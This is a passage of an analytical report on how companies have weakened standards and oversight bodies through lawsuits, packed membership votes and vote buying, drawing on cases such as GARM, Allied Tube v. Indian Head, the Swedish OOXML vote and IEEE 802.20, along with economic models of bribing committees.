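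### The closure of GARM

The World Federation of Advertisers, a trade body, launched the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) in 2019 to develop common standards for keeping advertisements away from harmful online content. In August 2024 X Corp, which runs Elon Musk's social network X, sued the federation and several of its members, accusing them of using GARM to organise an illegal boycott that had cost X billions of dollars. Days later the federation announced that it would wind GARM down, according to Engadget's *X and an advertising trade group settle a legal dispute* (2026).

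The case continued after GARM closed, because closing a body does not remove liability for what it has already done. X expanded the suit in February 2025. Judge Jane Boyle dismissed it in March 2026, nineteen months after X filed it. She wrote that X "has not stated an antitrust injury", according to MediaPost's *Judge Tosses Musk's WFA Ad Boycott Suit*. This means that even if all of X's allegations were true, X had not suffered the kind of harm that competition law is meant to prevent. The same court had already dismissed a similar suit by the video platform Rumble, according to JURIST's *US federal judge dismisses Trump-tied media company's antitrust lawsuit*.

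X lost in court and appealed, then dropped its claims in a settlement on 29 July 2026. Sriram (2026) reported in *X, World Federation of Advertisers Settle Litigation Over GARM Dispute* that the federation promised not to revive GARM or create a similar programme. The settlement therefore made GARM's closure, which came within a week of the lawsuit, permanent.

A month before the lawsuit, the US House Judiciary Committee published a report accusing GARM of colluding against conservative media, so the federation also faced political pressure. GARM was also just one project within a larger trade body, which could give it up to protect the rest of its work. But the timing makes the lawsuit the most likely trigger, and the World Federation of Advertisers' *WFA Annual Report 2024* (2024) listed the legal disputes first among the year's challenges.

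### The net-zero finance alliances

Many banks, insurers and asset managers left their climate alliances without having been sued. They had formed these groups to coordinate cuts in the emissions linked to their business. Some US lawmakers alleged that membership broke antitrust law.

The insurers' alliance lost half its members in 2023. Munich Re named "material antitrust risks" among its reasons for leaving, according to NTD's *As Banks Quit UN Climate Alliance*. The asset managers' group suspended its activities in January 2025 after BlackRock and other large members left.

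The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, launched in 2021, had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). Trellis' *Net Zero Banking Alliance folds, marking a new phase for climate finance* (2025) reported that about 120 remained when it closed in October 2025. Only about a fifth of its members had left, but they included JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and HSBC. The remaining banks voted to shut it down (Insurance Journal, 2025).

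These alliances are weaker evidence than GARM because so much else changed at the same time. The exits from the banking alliance began after Donald Trump won the 2024 election promising more oil and gas drilling, and a bank might have left to stay on good terms with the new government. Carbon Brief's *Banking alliance folds*, summarising the Financial Times, mentions threats of litigation but also political pressure and the members' failure to meet their own targets. Banks that lend to oil companies also had commercial reasons to leave, and could have cited legal risk because it sounded more respectable than profit.

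The members had also tried to save the banking alliance by turning its mandatory requirements into guidance. Companies that only share guidance are harder to accuse of an illegal agreement. But the change left the alliance with less control over its members, and the alliance closed anyway.

### Lawsuits over AI

AI companies already face an accusation much like the one against GARM. According to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), an antitrust suit claims that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paid subscribers. Subscribers may find it easier than X did to show the kind of harm the law requires, because competition law mainly protects customers. Even if a judge dismisses the suit, a company that had to defend it may hesitate to agree with its competitors on the next safety measure.

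In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). A subpoena is a legally binding demand for documents or testimony. OpenAI sent these as part of its legal battle with Musk, but the nonprofits called them overly broad and a form of intimidation.

One subpoena went to Encode, a group that supported SB 53, California's law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. It was for documents about any role Musk had in founding Encode, and for Encode's communications with Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. *OpenAI #15*, a critical commentary by thezvi, includes an account by Encode's Nathan Calvin, who said a sheriff's deputy brought the subpoena to his home at dinner time. He said the documents did not exist.

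OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denied trying to intimidate anyone. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports his explanation that Encode had taken Musk's side in the lawsuit and OpenAI wanted to know about any conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. Kwon also said that having a sheriff deliver subpoenas was standard procedure and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53.

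Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, so OpenAI had a fair reason to ask whether Musk was behind it. That reason would not apply to a group that had taken no part in the case. Either group would have to search its files and probably hire a lawyer to answer a subpoena, even if it had nothing to hand over. A judge can narrow or cancel an excessive subpoena, but asking a judge to do so also costs money. A company involved in a lawsuit could send the same kind of subpoena to members of a standards committee.

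Companies can also challenge in court the laws that give public bodies their powers. Musk's AI company xAI has asked a federal court to block Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools, which make fake nude images of real people. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the US Justice Department supported xAI in August 2026, while the judge was considering an injunction. The department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give its views on a lawsuit it isn't part of, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026).

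A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) describes a later federal proposal that singles out Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", although Colorado had already repealed the law.

Lawsuits might make a small nonprofit run out of money for lawyers, but they are unlikely to do that to a state. However, a plaintiff who wins a single injunction against a statute can remove the powers of every official who relies on that statute.

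### Are AI-drafted lawsuits making this cheaper?

Generative AI has made it easier to write a complaint, and many more people now sue without a lawyer. People without lawyers filed about 23,000 US federal lawsuits a year between 2005 and 2022, but 41,490 in 2025 and 29,323 in 2026 by May, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026). *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases and found that the self-represented share rose from a steady 11% to 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found almost the same increase in a separate analysis of about 2.8 million filings.

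Shah and Levy found the increase only in types of case that depend on formulaic documents, not in more complex types. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* gives civil rights complaints, consumer credit disputes and foreclosures as examples of formulaic cases. AI has therefore probably not made a large antitrust case like X's much cheaper to bring. The suits that individual Scientologists filed against the IRS are closer to the kind that AI makes easy, because thousands of people made similar claims.

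MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* reports that self-represented plaintiffs still hardly ever win, and that some data suggest courts dismiss AI-drafted suits earlier than others. Early dismissal shortens the delay a suit can cause, but the defendant still has to respond. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI-drafted suit costs $5,000 to bring and that the oversight body spends $40,000 getting it dismissed. Fifty such suits would use up the body's $2 million reserve and cost the plaintiffs $250,000, a tenth of the price of the five conventional suits in the earlier example. Filing fees, at $405 per suit in federal court, would make up only about $20,000 of the plaintiffs' $250,000.

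A company could not easily do this alone. In US federal courts it has to appear through a lawyer, who risks penalties for filing frivolous claims, so it would need many individuals willing to sue in their own names.

Defendants are already paying more. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) cites a law firm's finding that employment suits by people without lawyers rose by 49% in 2025. The figures are good evidence that suing in bulk has become cheaper, but they are not evidence that anyone is doing it to an oversight body, because thousands of unconnected grievances would produce the same statistics as an organised campaign.

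### Why courts rarely punish a lawsuit

The US Constitution protects the right to petition the government, which includes going to court, so a lawsuit normally cannot count as an antitrust violation, even if it hurts a competitor. The exception is a sham lawsuit, which the Supreme Court defined in Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures (1993). In that case, film studios had sued a hotel operator for copyright infringement because it rented films to its guests, and the operator replied that the suit was just meant to suppress competition.

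The Court set a two-step test. The suit must first be objectively baseless, meaning that no reasonable litigant could realistically expect to win. Only then may a judge ask whether the plaintiff wanted to hurt a competitor through the process of suing, regardless of the outcome. The studios had lost their copyright claim, but it had been arguable, so the operator could not call it a sham.

Under this test, a judge considers motive only after finding the claim baseless, so a plaintiff with an arguable case is safe even if it openly wants to wear the other side down. Frantz reported that Hubbard once wrote that the purpose of a lawsuit was "to harass and discourage rather than win", but a judge would not consider that statement if the claim was arguable.

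Some courts apply a less strict test to a long series of suits. In 1994 the federal appeals court in San Francisco asked whether the plaintiffs had filed their suits without caring whether the claims had merit. They had won more than half of the cases with known results, so the court found no sham.

Anti-SLAPP laws let some defendants end a lawsuit sooner. SLAPP stands for strategic lawsuit against public participation, a suit that punishes someone for speaking on a public issue. California's law lets the defendant ask for an early dismissal, which usually halts demands for documents. The plaintiff must then show that it will probably win, or pay the defendant's legal fees. In the cost model, these rules shorten the delay and protect the reserve.

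This law worked against X Corp when it sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had collected data from X for critical reports. The judge dismissed the case and noted that it was about punishing the group for its speech, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp.'s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers*.

These laws would give more help to an AI safety group that publishes a harsh report than to a standards body whose members disagree about who may vote. Some US states have no such law, and federal courts disagree about whether to apply the state laws. A 2024 EU directive requires member countries to allow early dismissal of clearly unfounded suits against public participation, but only in cross-border cases.

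A body can also sue its opponent afterwards for abuse of process (using a court procedure for a purpose it was not meant for) or malicious prosecution (bringing a baseless case out of malice). The Cult Awareness Network, a US nonprofit that warned people about religious groups it considered dangerous, sued the Church of Scientology for malicious prosecution. It alleged that church members had filed 21 suits against it in 17 months, from New York to California, to bankrupt it. Nearly all the suits accused the network of refusing the plaintiffs membership or entry to its meetings.

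Two lower courts rejected the Cult Awareness Network's claim because it had not shown that the earlier suits ended with a ruling on the facts, and because they considered legal costs an ordinary burden of being sued. The Illinois Supreme Court reversed them in *Cult Awareness Network v. Church of Scientology International* (1997). Chief Justice Freeman wrote that the old requirement of a ruling on the facts let a plaintiff escape liability by dropping a frivolous suit in time. He also found that such an "onslaught of litigation" could hardly be an ordinary burden if the network proved its allegations. The network would still have had to prove malice and the lack of probable cause, which he called "no easy hurdle". The ruling only allowed the case to continue, and the network had declared bankruptcy in 1996.

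A separate lawsuit had bankrupted the network. In 1991 "deprogrammers", who tried to make people abandon their religion, took an 18-year-old named Jason Scott from his home and held him against his will to make him leave a Pentecostal church. He sued, and a jury found that a deprogrammer had forcibly detained him. The network had to pay $1.08 million because one of its volunteers was involved, and its lawyers warned that this threatened other advocacy groups. The Seattle Times' *Supreme Court Rules Against Anti-Cult Network* (1999) reported that the US Supreme Court left the award in place.

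Scott's lawyer, Kendrick Moxon, also represented many of the Scientologists who were suing the network. Moxon said he took Scott's case as a matter of religious freedom. If judges could dismiss lawsuits because a defendant's enemies helped bring them, they might have dismissed Scott's, leaving him with no remedy for a real wrong.

After the bankruptcy, a group whose lawyer was a Scientologist bought the network's name, logo and telephone number, though the church denied any connection with the buyers. By January 1997 the new Cult Awareness Network was mailing a brochure that praised Scientology, and anyone who called the old number for advice reached the new owners.

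## How have companies packed the votes of standards bodies?

A company can delay a standard with a lawsuit, but it needs votes to change the standard's content. Many standards bodies give a vote to anyone who joins and pays a modest fee, so companies have enrolled employees, sales agents and business partners shortly before important decisions. A 1980 case at a US fire-safety association is the best documented, because the dispute went to a jury and then to the Supreme Court.

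### Steel against plastic

The National Fire Protection Association is a private body whose members come from industry, labour, universities, insurers, fire services and government. Every three years it revises the National Electrical Code, a set of rules for wiring buildings. According to the US Supreme Court opinions in Allied Tube v. Indian Head (1988), 25 states adopted the edition at issue in that case word for word, and 19 more made only minor changes. Many insurers and electrical inspectors also rejected products that the code left out.

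Electrical conduit, the tubing that carries wires through walls and floors, was almost all steel in 1980. Indian Head, which was starting to sell plastic conduit, asked the association to add it to the 1981 code. The company said plastic was easier to bend and cheaper to install, but scientists had some reason to fear that it would give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire. The responsible expert panel approved the proposal in December 1979, according to the US Department of Justice and FTC's *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae*. The proposal then needed a simple majority of the members present at the 1980 annual meeting.

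Allied Tube & Conduit, the largest US producer of steel conduit, agreed with other steel interests to pack that meeting. Together they recruited 230 people and paid more than $100,000 for their membership, registration and attendance. Allied alone recruited 155, including staff from two divisions that sold no electrical products and the wife of a sales director.

Group leaders told the recruits where to sit, and used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell them when and how to vote. Few recruits had the technical documents they needed to follow the discussion, and none spoke. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted against it, the other members supported plastic by 390 to 164.

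Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which let the result stand. The board reasoned that the steel group had circumvented the rules without breaking them.

### Why obeying the rules was no defence

Indian Head sued Allied under antitrust law in 1981. Allied admitted conspiring to keep plastic out of the code and having a financial interest in doing so. The jury found that Allied had broken none of the association's rules and had acted at least partly because it genuinely believed plastic was unsafe. But the jury also found that Allied had subverted the association's process and unreasonably restrained trade. It awarded Indian Head $3.8 million for lost profits, which antitrust law triples to $11.4 million.

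The trial judge threw out the verdict. The right to petition the government, which protects most lawsuits from antitrust claims, also protects companies that lobby for laws that hurt their competitors. Lawyers call this protection Noerr immunity, after a 1961 case about a railroad publicity campaign against truckers. Governments routinely copied the code into law, so the judge considered the association "akin to a legislature" and treated Allied's campaign as lobbying. An appeals court disagreed, and so did the Supreme Court, by seven votes to two.

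Justice William Brennan wrote for the majority that no government had given the association official authority, and that many of the people deciding had a financial interest in restricting competition. Allied's better argument was that state governments relied so heavily on the code that packing the meeting may have been the most effective way to influence their laws. Brennan accepted that Allied genuinely wanted to influence legislation, but he denied that this aim protected every method. He noted that bribery might also be the most effective way to influence an official. If the aim were enough, competitors could fix a price among themselves and call it a proposal to a regulator.

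Allied lost because it had packed a vote in a private association that set product standards. Antitrust law lets competitors write such standards together only on the understanding that they will do so impartially. Allied could have tried to persuade the association's existing members, but it recruited enough new ones to decide the vote itself. Its "literal compliance" with the association's rules did not protect it, because an association cannot make anticompetitive conduct lawful by adopting rules too weak to prevent it.

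Justice Byron White, joined by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, feared that the ruling would drive experts away from standards bodies. More than 400 private organisations wrote such codes, and the people who knew most about a product were usually those who made or sold it or a competing product. White argued that a company that honestly warned against a dangerous product might now face triple damages if the warning succeeded. Brennan replied that the decision covered only interested parties who exercised decision-making power, and that Allied remained free to present accurate scientific evidence. Brennan's reply answers only part of White's objection, because a manufacturer's expert on a standards committee usually votes as well as argues.

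Indian Head could sue because the packed vote had reduced its sales. If companies instead packed a committee to weaken a safety requirement that applied to all of them, the public would be harmed, and there might be no competitor that could sue over lost profits.

The association approved plastic conduit for buildings of fewer than three storeys in its 1984 code and for all buildings in 1987. Approving it for low buildings first suggests that the worry about high-rise fires was more than a pretext. The steel companies' four-vote victory kept plastic conduit out of the code for one three-year edition, and out of taller buildings for two. By the time the Supreme Court ruled in 1988, Indian Head had already won the technical argument and was seeking only damages.

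### Late joiners in Sweden

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, run a joint committee on information technology called JTC 1. Like JTC 21, the European committee on AI, it gives votes to countries, not companies. In December 2006 an industry association submitted Office Open XML (OOXML), Microsoft's format for documents, spreadsheets and presentations, to JTC 1's fast-track procedure. A rival format, OpenDocument, was already an ISO standard. Approval would help Microsoft sell to governments that insisted on standard formats.

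In Sweden, companies could pay 17,000 kronor, or about $2,500, to join the working group that decided the country's position on OOXML, Microsoft's document format. BetaNews reported in *Swedish Standards Vote on OOXML Declared Invalid, SIS to Abstain* that 23 new members joined, some as late as the day before the vote in August 2007. The blogger Krantz listed 18 of them, all Microsoft business partners. According to The Register's *Microsoft accused of ballot stuffing in standards vote* (2007), the group voted for OOXML by 25 to 6, with three abstentions, although observers had expected it to lose. If all 23 newcomers voted yes, the older members opposed it by six votes to two.

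A Microsoft employee had e-mailed two partners asking them to take part in the Swedish vote. According to Microsoft's blog post *Open XML*, the employee told them to pay their own membership fees but also mentioned marketing activities and extra support. The employee withdrew the offer within hours, and Microsoft's Swedish managers reported it to the Swedish Standards Institute, which ran the working group. Microsoft said that the message broke company policy and did not affect the vote. But BetaNews reported that another Microsoft manager had told Computerworld that the offer included money, although he implied that none was paid.

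Microsoft pointed out that the rules allowed late joining and that both sides had used it. IBM had telephoned many of the same companies and urged them to join and vote no, and Google, which opposed the format, had also joined late. The withdrawn e-mail is evidence of one attempt to buy support, but it doesn't show that Microsoft paid for the other votes. Still, a company that makes its money selling Microsoft products has a reason to do what Microsoft asks even if nobody offers it anything.

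The institute annulled the vote within days, because it had evidence that one participant had voted more than once, as The Register's *SIS nixes OOXML approval* (2007) reported, and not because of the late joiners. The international ballot closed only days later, too soon to hold a second vote, so Sweden abstained.

### From defeat to approval

To pass the international ballot, OOXML needed at least two-thirds of the votes from JTC 1's participating members to be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all national votes, including those of observers, to be against. Abstentions didn't count in either calculation. Edge (2007) argued in *OOXML loses a battle* that Sweden would have voted no without the newcomers, so its abstention still helped Microsoft.

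Countries could also upgrade their status shortly before voting. In the last weeks before the ballot closed on 2 September 2007, eleven observer countries became participating members, which gave their votes more weight. Nine of them voted for OOXML, one voted against it and one abstained. Edge found this suspicious but acknowledged that any role Microsoft played was speculative.

OOXML failed both tests anyway. Only 53% of the participating members' votes were in favour, and 26% of all votes were against. The ballot produced 3,500 comments, which the organisers reduced to just over 1,000 separate issues for a five-day meeting in Geneva in February 2008. Delegates discussed the issues that countries considered most important and voted on the rest. Countries then had 30 days to change their original votes.

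This time the participating members approved the format by 24 votes to 8, or 75%, and only 14% of all national votes were against it. Nine participating members abstained, so the 24 supporters made up only 59% of those entitled to vote. ISO (2008) credited the revisions in Geneva with winning over enough opponents. Critics doubted that delegates could review a specification of some 6,000 pages so quickly. *Office Open XML Officially Approved As International Standard* (Mara, 2008) reported questions about several last-minute switches, especially Norway's. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed, but ISO announced that the appeals had too little support to stop publication.

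The new participating members probably did not decide the final result. If all eleven voted as they had in September, the other participating members still approved the format by 15 to 7, just over two-thirds. Sweden's packed vote never reached the international count. Recruitment may have helped keep OOXML close enough to approval to be worth reviving, but the countries that changed their votes between the two ballots mattered more.

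### Members who stopped voting

As a side effect, the recruitment enlarged SC 34, the JTC 1 subcommittee responsible for document formats. It grew from 23 member countries at the end of 2006 to 48 by the end of August 2007, according to *P Country Upgrades Continue* (Updegrove, 2007). Some of the new members joined with full voting rights and others soon acquired them, which brought the number of voting members to 38. Andy Updegrove, a standards blogger who opposed OOXML, expected the subcommittee to play a central part in any further decision on the format.

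SC 34 was also responsible for several unrelated standards. Its ballots counted only if at least half of the voting members responded, and an abstention counted as a response. Updegrove (2007), in *OOXML Payback Time as Global Standards Work in SC 34*, reported that after the OOXML ballot closed, three ballots in a row failed and only one recently added voting member responded to any of them.

Ken Holman, who managed the subcommittee's secretariat, sent members increasingly desperate reminders. On 30 September he told them that only seven of the 38 had answered a current ballot, which needed 20 replies. He asked countries that cared only about OOXML to become observers again, and said they could still attend and vote at the February meeting. A week later, he reported that no ballot since the influx had received enough replies. One of the failed ballots merely proposed a formal relationship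 with another organisation, a question Holman had already put to members more than once.

Updegrove calculated that two of the three ballots would have passed without the new members. A reader commenting on the post disagreed, saying that two would have failed even with the old membership of 30. By that count, the new members caused only one of the failures. With 30 voting members, 15 replies would have been enough, so the newcomers can be blamed only for ballots that got at least 15 replies but fewer than Holman's figure of 20. The reader traced the problem to 2006, when countries that had voted on the rival OpenDocument format also stopped taking part. Holman had complained of a "disappointing response" in late August, before the last new members arrived, so the influx made an existing weakness worse.

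The ISO/IEC rules required the secretariat to notify the chief executive if a voting member persistently failed to take part or vote. The chief executive would then remind the country of its duties, and a country that gave no satisfactory answer automatically became an observer. Until then, each inactive member still raised the number of replies the subcommittee needed. The commenter added that the rule might remove countries that had been inactive since 2006 before it removed the new arrivals.

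This gridlock could have happened without anyone planning it. Countries that joined for one decision had little reason to read ballots about other standards, and under SC 34's rules their lack of interest had much the same effect as a boycott.

### Suspected dominance at the IEEE

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which publishes the Wi-Fi standards, makes it harder to join just to take part in a single vote. In its 802 working groups, individuals hold the votes and earn them by attending meetings. But a company can pay many people to attend, including consultants whose connection to it is not obvious.

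The 802.20 group was writing a standard for mobile broadband. In May 2006, participants were warned that disclosures of their true affiliations had been "materially incomplete" and that the group "has become dominated" (quoted in full in *Update on IEEE 802.20*, Mills, 2006). The IEEE's standards board suspended the group in June. *Status of 802.20* (Mills, 2006) gives two main reasons: members had filed appeals since the group began, with three still pending, and a preliminary investigation had found a lack of transparency and possible dominance.

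Neither memo named a company. Fierce Network reported estimates that the chip maker Qualcomm held between two-thirds and three-quarters of the votes. Qualcomm in turn accused Intel and Motorola of stalling the work to protect WiMAX, a competing technology.

In September 2006 the board decided to replace all the group's officers and dissolve its balloting groups, according to Government Technology's *IEEE-SA Adopts Plan to Move 802.20 Broadband Wireless Standard Forward*. At each meeting, participants now had to name anyone who had directly or indirectly requested, paid for or sponsored their attendance. The board also took complaints like Qualcomm's seriously. The IEEE 802 Executive Committee's *Statement on Conflicts of Interest* (2006) defined domination to include deliberately blocking a standard as well as forcing one through.

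Even after disclosure, one company still had 32% of the voting members and had made up as much as 65% of the voters at some meetings, the group's new chair reported in July 2007. A rival group with 28% could block progress at times. Some members had never voted no on anything important, and others had never voted yes, according to the minutes published by IEEE (2007). That evening the overseers voted seven to none to give each company or other organisation a single vote, however many people it sent.

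The group then finished its work, and by June 2008 the IEEE had approved an 802.20 standard (Sherman, 2008, in the e-mail thread *Motion to return 802.20 to individual voting rights*). The overseers later restored individual voting by nine votes to none, according to Gilb's *Ballot results, UC-EC motion to return 802.20 to normal operation*. Giving each organisation one vote may have helped break the deadlock, but so may the group's new officers and outside supervision.

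### Two camps and no standard

Another IEEE task group, 802.15.3a, began work in December 2002 on ultra-wideband, a technology for sending data very quickly over short distances. Two industry alliances backed incompatible designs, and a design needed 75% of the votes to win. The group failed to produce any standard, although its chair accused neither side of packing.

In a July 2004 roll call, one design received 73 votes and the other 74, with five abstentions, according to IEEE (2004). In another round, recorded in the IEEE minutes, one design led 89 to 65. It then lost its confirmation vote 96 to 69, because 58% in favor was less than the share required. With 165 people voting, 42 opponents could block a design, and each camp had far more than that.

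The chair of the parent working group told IEEE staff that the process was in "total deadlock". Heile (2006) wrote in *withdrawal of the 802.15.3a PAR* that one alliance was willing to support a joint proposal, but the other refused and had enough votes to block it. In January 2006 the group voted to disband, with 94.7% in favor according to Microwave Journal. Both alliances announced that they would sell their own versions and let customers choose (RCR Wireless News, *Plans for UWB standard end in acrimony*, 2006).

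A 75% threshold makes it much harder to pass a standard with recruited votes. The steel companies, for instance, would have needed hundreds more recruits to get a proposal approved by that margin. But the threshold also makes it easier to block a standard, which was all the steel companies wanted. Under a 75% rule, they could have defeated the plastic proposal with 131 votes against its 390 supporters, and 164 members besides the recruits may already have opposed it, which would have been enough.

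### Quick votes and slow remedies

The fire-safety association and the Swedish institute both let people vote almost as soon as they had paid. Recruits therefore had to cooperate only briefly, and winning a single decision could justify the whole expense. At the Swedish institute's fee, 23 memberships cost about $57,500, a trivial amount for a company of Microsoft's size. A waiting period would have kept the last-minute recruits from voting at both organizations. It would have done less at the IEEE, where members already had to earn their votes by attending meetings. A company can meet that requirement by paying people to attend for years, which gives it influence over every decision the group makes.

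Remedying a packed vote took much longer than recruiting the voters. Indian Head waited eight years for its Supreme Court ruling, and SC 34 could demote inactive members only after they had missed votes and ignored a reminder. The Swedish institute acted faster, but only because it found evidence of double voting. If everyone had voted once, the 25 to 6 result would probably have stood.

The IEEE's principles prohibit domination itself, so it could step in without catching anyone cheating. It did so before the 802.20 group had finished its standard, though only after years of appeals. Someone still had to decide who was dominating the group, and many of the people who understood the technology worked for companies with a stake in it. When the IEEE chose supervisors from its own executive committee, seven members were excluded or withdrew because of possible conflicts of interest.

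## What does it cost to buy control of a vote?

A packed vote is cheapest where few members normally take part. To win by simple majority, a company has to recruit enough new voters to cover its expected margin of defeat, plus one:

recruits needed = votes against − votes for + 1

### Counting recruits

Suppose an invented standards body has 300 members and charges a $2,500 membership fee. If 20% of the members vote and a company expects to lose by 35 to 25, it needs 11 recruits to win, whose fees total $27,500. If 60% vote and split in the same proportion, the company would lose by 105 to 75, so it needs 31 recruits, for $77,500. Tripling the turnout nearly triples the price, even though the members' opinions haven't changed.

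Winning over existing voters takes fewer people than recruiting new members, because each convert also takes a vote away from the opposition. At 20% turnout, six converts have the same effect as 11 recruits. The company could also seek proxies from the 240 members who don't vote. Each proxy counts as much as a recruit, and the company pays no membership fee.

The steel companies that packed the 1980 fire-safety meeting spent at least $435 on each of their 230 recruits. If all the recruits voted as instructed, the formula shows that the companies needed 390 − 164 + 1 = 227 of them, so they had only three to spare. In Sweden, if all 23 late joiners voted yes, five would have been enough, which would have cost about $12,500 at the fee Krantz reported. These figures exclude the work of finding recruits and anything the recruits expected in return.

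### Bribing a committee for nine dollars

Bribing people who already have a vote can, in theory, cost almost nothing. In *Bribing Voters*, the economist Ernesto Dal Bó (2007) showed that an outsider can control a committee "at no cost" by rewarding decisive votes differently from other votes. An earlier draft (Dal Bó, 2004) explains the idea with three neighbours voting on a developer's offer for their green space, and the same method works in larger committees.

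Suppose nine members vote on a proposal that needs five votes, and that each member would lose the equivalent of $10,000 if it passed. Without a bribe, they would reject it. A buyer promises every member $1 for voting yes, plus $10,000 if that vote is decisive. A yes vote is decisive only if exactly four other members vote yes.

| Other members voting yes | Effect of one more yes vote | Payment for it | Member's net gain from voting yes |
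|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | None, the proposal fails anyway | $1 | $1 |
| 4 | The proposal passes, and the member loses $10,000 | $10,001 | $1 |
| 5 to 8 | None, the proposal passes anyway | $1 | $1 |

Each member is a dollar better off voting yes, whatever the others do. All nine therefore vote yes, so nobody's vote is decisive and the buyer owes only $9. The members together lose $90,000. The buyer would have had to pay a member deciding alone more than $10,000, so the committee is cheaper to bribe than a single person. The buyer doesn't need all nine members. With six yes votes, the proposal would still pass if any one of the six changed sides, so none is decisive.

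Discussing the offer doesn't help the members, because even if they all agreed to vote no, each would still gain a dollar by voting yes. They would need a binding contract that penalised yes votes, and few committees have one.

The scheme also requires the buyer to see how each member votes, and the members to care only about the outcome and the money. It fails if the rules require unanimity, because every vote is then decisive and the buyer has to compensate all nine members. But unanimity also lets a company block any proposal by winning over one member.

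The members must also believe that the buyer will pay. If exactly five voted yes, all five votes would be decisive and the buyer would owe $50,005, but the members could hardly sue for an unpaid bribe. Dal Bó answers that a large company may deal with a long series of committees and keep its promises to protect its reputation with the next one.

A secret ballot defeats the nine-dollar scheme because the buyer cannot tell who voted yes. Votes can still be bought, but they are far more expensive. The buyer could promise five members slightly more than $10,000 each if the proposal passes, and would then actually have to pay about $50,000.

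Proxies remove this protection, because a buyer who holds a member's proxy casts the member's vote and doesn't have to trust the member or check the ballot. Anyone who collected powers of attorney for AFRINIC's June 2025 election could be equally sure how those votes would be cast, although nobody has documented anyone paying for one.

Open voting can be safer than secrecy if members answer to someone who would punish a bad vote. Suppose a visible yes vote does $3,000 of damage to a member's reputation or career. The buyer must cover that damage even when the vote is not decisive, so six members cost $18,000, which is still less than the $50,000 needed under a secret ballot. At $9,000 each, the six would cost $54,000, and open voting would be slightly safer. Dal Bó recommends secrecy unless the pressure on members is strong and comes from people who can tell a good vote from a bad one.

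A promise to pay extra for decisive votes would be awkward to explain to an engineer on a standards committee. Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024), in *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, studied a simpler offer, in which the buyer pays a fixed price for a yes vote without knowing how strongly each member objects. In their main example, there are three members, and two yes votes pass the proposal. In dollar terms, suppose each member would lose between $0 and $10,000 if the proposal passed.

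A buyer who bribes only two members has to pay each the full $10,000 to be certain of winning, because the proposal cannot pass without both of them. If the buyer offers money to all three, each knows that the other two may pass the proposal anyway, so about $2,960 each is enough and the total falls from $20,000 to about $8,900. Louis-Sidois and Musolff found that the cheapest plan always involves bribing at least about 50% more members than the vote requires, or the whole committee if it is too small for that. In a committee of nine that needs five votes, the buyer would bribe at least seven. The number rises as the members' objections vary more in strength, and with enough variation it is cheapest to bribe everyone, even in a large committee. They also found that the cost of buying a committee less than doubles when its size and the number of votes needed both double.

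Dal Bó suggests that his result may explain why interest groups seem to obtain political favours worth far more than they spend. But there are other explanations. Neither the standards disputes nor the AFRINIC case produced evidence of an offer that depended on a vote being decisive. The models are better evidence of a weakness in majority voting than of what companies do.

### When a rival can bid

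A second buyer makes votes more expensive. *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) examines a contest in which two buyers make offers in turn and the losing buyer always gets a last chance to break up the other's majority. It shows that the first buyer may spend less by buying more votes than it needs.

Suppose the nine members have no opinion of their own and accept the better offer, staying with the first buyer if the offers are equal. The rival has $30,000 to spend. If the first buyer pays for just five votes, the rival can win by outbidding it for one of them, so the first buyer must pay all five members $30,000 each. Each extra vote the first buyer buys forces the rival to split the same $30,000 among more members.

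| Votes the first buyer pays for | Votes the rival must win back | Price of each vote | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | $30,000 | $150,000 |
| 6 | 2 | $15,000 | $90,000 |
| 7 | 3 | $10,000 | $70,000 |
| 8 | 4 | $7,500 | $60,000 |
| 9 | 5 | $6,000 | $54,000 |

Buying the whole committee costs about a third as much as buying a bare majority. Groseclose and Snyder (2000), in *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions*, accepted a counterexample to one of their original propositions but still expected bare majorities to be rare. Players in a laboratory version of the vote-buying game bought supermajorities, although the model predicted their behaviour less well when both sides made offers at the same time.

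The large surplus of late joiners in Sweden fits this logic, because IBM and Google were seeking opposing votes and anyone could join until the day before. It may also have a simpler explanation, such as that many Microsoft partners joined without anyone keeping count.

Competition between bidders protects a committee only if someone on the other side has money and a reason to spend it, as a rival manufacturer might. If a weaker safety standard would benefit every company in the industry and harm only the public, there may be no second bidder. Even if there is one, the members may vote for whichever side paid more.

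### Borrowed votes in companies

In a company, votes normally come with shares, so people with more votes also lose more if the company makes a bad decision. *The New Vote Buying* (Hu and Black, 2006) describes how investors separate votes from financial stakes. It calls it "empty voting" when someone holds more votes than their financial stake would justify.

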